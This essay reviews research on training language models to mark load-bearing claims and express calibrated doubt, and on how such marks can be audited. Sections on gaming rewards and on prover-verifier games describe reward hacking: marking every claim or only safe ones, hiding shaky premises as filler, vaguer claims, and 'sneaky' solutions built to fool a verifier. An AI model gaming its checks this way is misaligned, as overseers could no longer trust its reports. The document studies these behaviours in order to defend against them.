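Models that were only told to express doubt tended to do so vaguely, for instance about someone's whole early life. The trained models named the detail they were unsure of, so a reader would know what to look up. However, "I am not sure when she was born" doesn't offer a likely date.

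In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) kept the likely answers and gave each a probability. They sampled many paragraphs on the same topic from Llama 2 7B and had a stronger model summarise them. If 90% of the paragraphs named the band Alt-J and 5% named Blur, the summary would give roughly those probabilities. They then trained Llama to write such summaries directly.

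A second stage rewarded the text for its effect on a reader, a small model that read the paragraph and estimated the probability of each possible answer to a related question. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the reader gave to the right answer, so a probability of 90% gave a reward of −0.1 and 5% gave −3.0. The model being trained could use any wording that led the reader to a good estimate.

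Human readers' estimates were better calibrated and at least as accurate with these paragraphs as with paragraphs from a model trained only for accuracy. But Band and colleagues note that their models make more imprecise claims, which still count as correct. In a sample biography of the racing car designer Rory Byrne, the model was 75% confident about the teams he had worked for and "certain" only that he had a profound impact on Formula 1.

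### Why one combined reward failed

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, moved from marking sentences to marking single claims. Their model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, reasons about a question and lists claims with a confidence for each. It then writes an answer from the claims whose confidence is above a threshold and shows the confidence beside each one.

They first tried to reward truth and honest confidence together:

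reward = sum over claims of [z + 1 − (z − p)² − ε]

Here z is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, p is the stated confidence, and ε is a fixed penalty per claim. The squared term, like the logarithm, gives the highest average reward when p equals the true probability. Even so, about 95% of the model's confidence scores ended up above 0.9. As the model learned to write mostly true claims, high confidence was usually right. The rewards for different answers also varied mainly with the truth of their claims, which obscured the signal about confidence.

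Liu and Wang therefore separated the two goals. They first taught confidence with preference pairs that made the same claims and differed only in the confidence and the reasoning behind it. They then rewarded only truth, and left the confidence numbers out of that update. On one set of questions, discrimination rose from 0.54 in the original model to 0.67 with this method, compared with 0.62 with the best combined reward.

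The results on biographies were less encouraging. The share of true claims rose from 46% to 66%, but discrimination fell from 0.69 to 0.68 and calibration error rose from 0.12 to 0.19. Liu and Wang also got poor results from reinforcement learning on confidence, even when they rewarded nothing else, whereas in LoVEC it worked about as well as preference pairs.

A confidence score also doesn't show whether the answer needs the claim. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) describes a model that can insert a marker of uncertainty into its reasoning. When asked which element discovered in 1782 has the symbol Te, the model correctly answered tellurium and inserted no marker, which the paper treats as the ideal outcome. But its reasoning wrongly said that tellurium was discovered in copper ore from the Urals, rather than gold ore from Transylvania. The model should have marked that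 detail as poorly supported, but not as a claim the answer depends on.

### What could a reward for marking dependence measure?

The nearest existing work trains programs to tag other people's text. *WarrantScore* (2026), for example, trains a small model to find the claims in peer reviews. No one has tested the rewards proposed here for a model that marks the claims its own answer depends on.

A developer could have people label the claims that sample answers depend on and reward the model for agreeing with them. This would teach the format, but labeling is slow, and people may mark claims that are merely relevant. Using models as the labelers would be cheaper. In *RIGOURATE* (2026), a panel of models picked out 10,641 sentences as the central claims of scientific papers, and leaving out any one model hardly changed the majority's choices. The labels are therefore stable, but they could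 still be wrong. The definition of a central claim also excludes background, which may contain a premise.

Another reward could use the negation test. A separate model reads the electric car answer and puts the chance of "yes" at 90%. When a program changes the consumption figure in the answer to 27 kWh per 100 km, the chance drops to 2%, a fall of 0.88. When the program instead changes the popularity claim so that electric cars are less popular, the chance stays at 90%. If the assistant marks each claim with a number m from 0 to 1, the reward can be −(m − fall)². Leaving the consumption figure unmarked (m = 0) then lowers the reward by 0.77, while leaving the popularity claim unmarked doesn't lower it. The program should draw its false values from errors that really occur and test groups of claims as well as single ones.

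A third possibility is to adapt the reader in Band and colleagues' method into a checker that sees only the conclusion and the marked claims, looks up those claims, and estimates how likely the conclusion is to be right. The reward is the natural logarithm of the probability the checker gives to the truth. In the example, if the "yes" is wrong, the checker might start out 80% sure that it is right. If the assistant marked the consumption figure, the checker finds the winter value and lowers its estimate to 5%, so the reward is ln 0.95 = −0.05. If the assistant marked only the popularity claim, the checker finds nothing wrong and stays at 80%, so the reward is ln 0.20 = −1.61. This reward favors marks that help a checker judge the conclusion, but training with it requires questions with known answers.

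### How a model could game these rewards

**Marking everything.** A checker that can look up every claim will find the bad consumption figure however many other claims are marked, so the model would lose nothing by marking them all. The developer could subtract a penalty for each mark, as Liu and Wang do for each claim. When they reward truth alone, a true claim adds 0.4 to the score and a false one subtracts 0.6, so a claim is worth writing only if it is more than 60% likely to be true. With a penalty of 0.1 per mark in the car answer, marking only the consumption figure would score −0.15 and marking all four claims −0.45. The penalty would also discourage marking the battery figure, which is correct, even though the answer depends on it, so the developer would need the negation reward as well.

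**Marking only safe claims.** The assistant could mark the battery figure, which will pass any check, and leave the consumption figure unmarked. Every mark it made would then be right. To prevent this, training can test unmarked claims too, and penalise a missing mark more than a needless one.

Rewards for support create a related incentive to replace doubtful premises with safe remarks. Under the logarithmic rule, an honestly scored claim that is 70% likely to be true earns −0.61 on average, while one that is 95% likely earns −0.20. This incentive disappears if training compares copies of the same answer that differ only in their marks, as the preference pairs in LoVEC do.

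**Passing off a shaky premise as filler.** The assistant could mention the consumption figure in a sentence about the car's popularity and leave it unmarked. A program can catch this by applying the deletion test to all the unmarked claims at once. If the "yes" no longer follows without them, a mark is missing. The assistant might respond by leaving out the figure and stating only that the range is 300 km, so the test should also penalise answers that don't state the premises they need.

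The model could learn to write vaguer claims, such as "The car is fairly efficient", which are hard to prove false and give a checker nothing to look up. A developer could set the checker a task that requires the detail, such as finding the fuel consumption at which the answer would change from "yes" to "no". A simpler defence is to train the model to mark finished text that it can't reword, but then it can't add a missing premise either.

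Liu and Wang's program also gives the whole answer a reward of −1 if the answer fails a relevance check, because the model could otherwise earn rewards for true statements that don't address the question.

### Why human approval can work against honest marks

Developers already train assistants on human approval. Raters choose between two answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the assistant learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters prefer plain statements to hedged ones, the assistant learns to drop its hedges.

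*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that raters in published collections of ratings slightly preferred answers without expressions of doubt, which appeared in 4.5% of the answers they chose and 5.0% of those they rejected. The reward model trained on these ratings penalized doubt much more strongly. Its average score was 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for confident phrases such as "I'm certain", and −1.86 for expressions of doubt.

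Newer reward models have the same fault. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including one that led a public ranking. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it followed "I'm not entirely sure". Hedging only the right answer reduced their accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%. Stating confidence as a number doesn't solve the problem, because reward models also score an identical answer higher when its stated confidence is higher, according to research cited in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026). Training on approval could therefore push the scores an assistant gives its claims towards 10 and encourage it to leave doubtful premises unmarked.

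Raters found the LoGU answers most helpful when the training aimed for doubt in about 20% of claims, and less helpful when it aimed for 60%. People may object mainly to doubt that is vague or constant, not to all doubt.

Dropping a hedge also misleads readers about as much as claiming confidence does. In an experiment in *Relying on the Unreliable*, 25 people saw only the opening words of an answer and decided whether to rely on it or look it up. They relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, as often as on confident ones, but looked up about 90% of the hedged answers. Overconfidence can also have lasting effects. When an assistant made five confident mistakes in the first 20 rounds of a quiz, people scored 86% in later rounds, even though its wording was accurate by then. Another group, who saw five needlessly hesitant answers instead, scored 98%. This is a reason to penalise overconfident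 marks more heavily than underconfident ones.

Fein and colleagues reduced the bias in all five reward models by finding the pattern of internal activity that separates hedged answers from direct ones and subtracting it. *Reward Bias Substitution* warns that fixing one bias can make training push the model toward another. A more direct solution for marks would be to hide them from the raters and exclude them from the training update based on the raters' approval. Liu and Wang similarly excluded confidence from the update when they rewarded truth.

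### Training against a sneaky opponent

If raters don't judge the marks, a program has to, and a model in training may learn to exploit that program's weaknesses. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) addressed this problem in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* by training the judge as well. They used school mathematics problems with known answers.

When they rewarded a model only for correct answers, its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at telling right ones from wrong ones. The researchers then trained two models in alternating rounds:

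1. A small "verifier" learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones.
2. A larger "prover" receives instructions to be either helpful or sneaky. In the helpful role, it earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role for incorrect ones that do.
3. The new solutions join the verifier's training material for the next round.

The verifier became harder to fool, and the sneaky solutions changed from obvious nonsense to work with small, isolated errors. One turned the words of the problem into the wrong equation, much as the car answer applies a correct formula to the wrong consumption figure. People with limited time also found the later sneaky solutions harder to judge, although the researchers say this pilot study had design flaws.

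The helpful solutions became more accurate and easier for people to check. By the end, they were about as easy to check as the original model's solutions and correct much more often. But they were correct less often than solutions from the model trained only for right answers, a loss the researchers call a "legibility tax".

The method worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. Training became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to check. The researchers suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it.

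A developer could apply this to marks by having the sneaky prover write wrong answers and place its marks to steer the verifier away from the faulty premise. The prover would probably find tricks nobody had listed in advance, and the verifier would learn from them. The method still needs known answers, so it would be hard to use on open-ended questions.

Kirchner and colleagues suggest avoiding the legibility tax by separating the model's reasoning from the explanation it gives. An assistant could reason in whatever way works best, then write a marked answer for the reader. The marks would describe the argument in that answer, which might differ from the reasoning that led the assistant to its conclusion.

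## How could anyone check that the marks are right?

A model trained with a reward to mark its claims may learn to exploit the program that grants the reward, so good scores in training are weak evidence that the marks are right. An outside tester can gather better evidence from new answers. Nobody appears to have run a full audit of such marks, but researchers have tried most parts of one separately.

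### Do the marks fall on the errors that matter?

Suppose the tester collects 100 answers with 25 claims each, and the assistant has marked 4 claims in each answer as load-bearing. That makes 400 marked claims out of 2,500, or 16%. Experts check every claim. Whenever they find a false one, they replace it with the truth and see whether the answer's conclusion still holds. They find 80 errors that change a conclusion, 60 of them on marked claims:

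coverage = answer-changing errors on marked claims ÷ all answer-changing errors = 60 ÷ 80 = 75%

A reader who checks only the 400 marked claims, 16% of the total, can catch 75% of the 80 errors. If the assistant had placed those marks at random, they would have fallen on about 13 of the errors, or 16%.

With only 80 errors, the true coverage could plausibly be from 65% to 83%, so this test is too small to distinguish the assistant from one that covers 70%. Readers who rely on the marks can catch at most 75% of the errors. If they recognise only 80% of the false claims they check, they catch 48 of the 80 errors, or 60%.

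An assistant that marks every claim gets 100% coverage, so the tester should compare assistants that mark the same number of claims. Random marks are also easy to beat, and a simple rule, such as marking every claim that contains a number, might do nearly as well as the assistant. In the electric car answer, that rule would mark the battery, the consumption and the range, along with only one piece of filler, the charging time.

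A tester who counts only errors in stated claims can overestimate coverage. Suppose another 20 answers are wrong because of an unstated premise, such as that the battery was full at the start. Marks can't cover a claim that isn't in the answer, so counting these errors lowers coverage to 60 out of 100.

Checking every claim is expensive. For *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had three professional annotators judge each of 1,913 claims from AI answers to questions about rumours on Japanese social media. This cost about $7.50 per claim, so checking 2,500 claims would cost almost $19,000. The annotators also couldn't settle 29% of the claims from the approved web sources. At that rate, they couldn't tell whether about 730 of the 2,500 claims were errors.

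The tester can avoid most of this work by planting errors in a text, as Wanner and colleagues did for VitalErrors, and asking the assistant to mark it, because the tester then knows where every error is. But planted errors may be easier for an assistant to spot than its own mistakes.

### Are the support labels right where it counts?

The tester also compares each support label, such as "well supported", with the experts' verdict. Suppose the labels are right for 95% of the 2,100 unmarked claims but only 60% of the 400 load-bearing ones. Overall accuracy is then (1,995 + 240) ÷ 2,500, or 89%, even though 4 in 10 of the labels that matter most are wrong. The tester should therefore report accuracy separately for the two groups.

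Niwa and colleagues found such a gap when they used six language models as fact-checkers. All six were less accurate on "main" claims, which directly answer the question, than on "sub" claims, which add related information. If the question is whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free, the main claim is that it generally is, and a sub claim is that the hospital may charge for treatment. Only a quarter of the claims were main, so an average over all claims mostly reflects the sub claims. The main claims weren't false more often than the sub claims. In each group, annotators rejected 22% of the claims they could settle.

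Like "vital", the "main" label describes how relevant a claim is, not whether the answer depends on it, so it would probably miss the consumption figure in the car answer. To test how well an assistant labels its premises, a tester would first need people to identify the claims the answer depends on.

People can agree very well on importance when the categories are simple. Two further annotators relabelled 50 of the Japanese claims as main, sub or irrelevant, and both matched the original label on 96% of them. Three sets of random labels, with each category as common as in the full benchmark, would have matched on about 30%. Judging whether a conclusion depends on a claim is harder, and nobody has shown that people agree as well on that. Similarly, in their work on nuggets, Pradeep and colleagues don't know how much human assessors differ from one another, so they can't say whether models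 differ from people more than people differ from each other. At least two people should therefore label the load-bearing claims separately, and the tester can calculate coverage with each person's labels. If one set gives 75% and the other 50%, the marks may be fine for one reasonable reading of the answers and poor for another.

### When the checker is also a model

Experts cost $7.50 a claim, so a tester may want to replace them with a program. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) tested five automated checkers on claims that people had already compared with source documents. The two best had almost the same overall accuracy, 76% for GPT-4 Turbo and 77% for a smaller model called Bespoke-7B, but they often rejected different claims. On 5 of 14 sets of claims, fewer than half of the claims rejected by either checker were rejected by both.

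On a set of expert questions, GPT-4 Turbo accepted 68% of the supported claims and rejected 53% of the unsupported ones. Suppose it checks answers in which 10% of claims are unsupported. It will reject 53% of those and 32% of the rest, which makes 34% of all claims, more than three times the real share. A tester who has measured both rates on a sample that people labelled can correct the total:

unsupported share = (share rejected − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate) = (34.1 − 32) ÷ (53 − 32) = 10%

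Godbole and Jia found that such adjustments can help, with caveats. But a corrected total doesn't show which claims the checker got wrong, and coverage depends on which claims those are.

The checkers had particular trouble with unsupported claims that reused the source's wording, catching only about half of them in summaries and long answers. "The CUPRA Born can go 328 km in cold weather" is an error of this type, because the car, the distance and the cold weather all appear in Green NCAP's results.

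These checkers are now old, and models can do well on narrower tasks. When Zhang and colleagues compared their AI judge with two people on 70 pairs of medical claims and quotes, the judge was stricter in every disagreement. Neither person found fault with any of the 30 claims it rated fully supported. A tester could reasonably use a model to compare claims with short quotes, and use experts for claims that require a search or a judgement about whether the answer depends on them.

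A worse problem is a checker that shares the assistant's mistakes. If both believe that 20 kWh per 100 km holds in winter, the assistant won't mark the figure as doubtful and the checker won't count it as an error. Suppose the checker in the worked example finds 50 of the 60 errors on marked claims but only 5 of the 20 on unmarked ones. The tester would calculate a coverage of 50 ÷ 55, or 91%, when the true coverage is 60 ÷ 80, or 75%.

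Adding more checkers helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses and measured how often they made the same mistakes. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, they provide about as much evidence as

n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

independent judges. For ten judges built from small open models, ρ was 0.21, so they were worth about 3.5. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but ρ was 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4.

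Choosing a checker from another company may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer make more similar errors, but among the strongest models that Hossain and colleagues tested, errors were about as similar across companies as within one. Using a different type of program may not solve it either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of an automated judge that worked in another way. Strong and weak models shared far fewer errors with each other, so a mixed panel provides more independent evidence, although a majority vote of the three strong models alone was still slightly more accurate.

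A tester can catch some of a checker's errors without experts by giving it both a claim and its negation. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that a model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. But a checker that consistently accepts the same falsehood as the assistant will pass this test, so the tester still needs a set of claims that people have checked.

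### Can readers predict what the assistant would do?

If a mark reads "the answer becomes 'no' above 22.2 kWh per 100 km", the assistant should say "no" when a user tells it that the car uses 27. The tester can show the marks to only some readers, ask all the readers to predict the assistant's answer to the altered question, and then compare their predictions with its actual answer. This measures what researchers call counterfactual simulatability, which is how well an explanation lets people predict a model's answers to related questions.

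Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran such a test on 18 models. A model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain why. Other models then predicted its verdict on a patient who differed in one or two details, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of avoidable mistakes that the explanation removes:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

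If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the gain is 0.06 ÷ 0.20, or 30%. The 18 models' explanations had gains of 11% to 37%, so they contained information about how the models decide.

But 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved. A mark on the principle would have misled a reader, because the decision depended on the victims' sex.

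People may gain less from explanations than models do. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Explanations raised their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5. An audit should therefore record confidence as well as accuracy, because marks could make readers more confident without making them better at predicting. The change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 6, depending on how the researchers altered the questions, so a tester should choose the alterations before seeing the marks.

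Answers in ordinary prose are harder to score, because no reader can predict the exact wording. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) splits each explanation into points and counts how many the model follows in its answer to a new, similar request. In one example, the model explained its advice on a blocked nose by listing an endoscopy, a test for bacteria and a saline rinse. For another patient with the same symptoms, it suggested only the rinse, so it scored 1 in 3. GPT-4 Turbo followed 81–89% of its points when it summarised news but 51–59% when it gave medical suggestions. A low score doesn't prove that the explanation was false, since a small difference between patients can justify different advice.

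The tester can also change the prompt and see what happens, without asking anyone to predict it. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automated this. In one investigation, Google's Gemma 3 misread a line of code that picks a random whole number. Given the inputs 10 and 2, the code returns a number from 2 to 11, but in 26 of 30 attempts Gemma's answer was 2 to 9. The input names, "max" and "min", had evidently caused the mistake, because Gemma made it only once in 30 attempts when the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b".

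To audit the marks, a tester would change one claim in the material the assistant works from and run the assistant 30 times on each version. If changing an unmarked claim often reverses the answer, a mark is missing. A full investigation by Karvonen and colleagues cost $1 to $2, far less than having people check a whole answer. They also tried three tools that read a model's internal state, but none helped another model predict the results. Running the experiment is therefore the safer choice for now.

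When a model was trained to explain itself, its explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones with specific statements that were often wrong. A developer could therefore get a good result by choosing a weak predictor for the test.

These tests check only whether the marks describe the assistant's behaviour, so the marks can pass even when the assistant's answers are wrong. For example, an assistant that always says "yes" below 22.2 kWh is easy to predict, but it will still leave a driver with a half-empty battery stranded.

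### An opponent who looks for missing marks

Testers who choose their own experiments may never think of the one that matters. They could instead have an opponent, human or AI, pick an unmarked claim in an answer and try to show that the conclusion depends on it. If the assistant had left the consumption figure unmarked, the opponent could cite the winter figure of 27 kWh per 100 km, divide 60 by 0.27 and show that the car stops after 222 km.

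The assistant or a second model could defend the marks, and a judge would decide whether they are right. This is a form of AI debate, in which two systems argue opposite sides for a judge who may know less than they do. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on 121 claims about COVID-19, such as that homemade cloth masks protect less well than surgical ones. The judges were 68 Americans, half with mainstream views on the pandemic and half with sceptical ones. In each debate, one copy of GPT-4o argued that the claim was true and another that it was false, over three rounds, and the judge could question both. In the comparison condition, a single GPT-4o adviser argued for one side, which was the right one about half the time. Each condition had 448 sessions.

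| | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, all judges | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Single adviser, all judges | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Debate, mainstream judges | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Single adviser, mainstream judges | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| Debate, sceptical judges | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Single adviser, sceptical judges | 59.3% | 64.3% |

About half of the judges who started with the right answer changed their minds when a single adviser argued for the wrong one. Someone who reads a persuasive answer with nobody to contradict it is in the same position. The advantage of debate was clear for mainstream judges, but for sceptical judges it was small enough to be due to chance.

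Debate also made the judges' confidence more accurate. Their Brier score (lower is better) was 0.23 after debates and 0.34 after sessions with one adviser. But 0.23 is only slightly better than the 0.25 someone would score by saying "50% sure" every time.

A newer experiment with stronger debaters supports the main result. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific developments. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41% to 58%, while a single adviser left it at about 50%. When AI models were the judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

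These experiments apply only partly to marks. Their judges decided whether a claim was true, whereas judges in an audit must decide whether the conclusion depends on it. That can be easier when a calculation settles it, as in the car example, and harder when the evidence adds up gradually. Every debate also had one true side, but most unmarked claims are filler, so an opponent who must challenge one will usually be wrong. Suppose 20 of 100 challenges are valid, and judges decide 70% of each kind correctly. They will uphold 14 valid challenges and 24 invalid ones, so most of the "missing marks" in the tester's report will be false alarms.

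The opponent should therefore be free to say that the marks are fine. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this arrangement on programming problems and visual puzzles. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. For three of five groups of models, the judge gave better verdicts when it heard the critic as well as the proposer. The critic made no difference for the other two groups, where it was no better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge tended to repeat its objections without checking them. Further rounds of argument did not measurably improve the verdicts, so one written challenge per answer may be enough.

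The tester can rely less on judges by accepting a challenge only if it includes a realistic change to the claim and a calculation or source showing that the conclusion no longer holds. Someone else can then repeat the steps. A challenge that passes proves that a mark is missing, but an opponent who finds none may simply be weak.

The tester can measure how well the opponent finds missing marks by secretly deleting 50 correct marks and counting how many of the deletions it notices. If it notices 45, or 90%, and also finds 18 marks that the assistant had left out, the assistant probably left out about 18 ÷ 0.9 = 20 in total. The true number could be higher, because the claims that an assistant fails to mark may be the ones whose importance is hardest to see.
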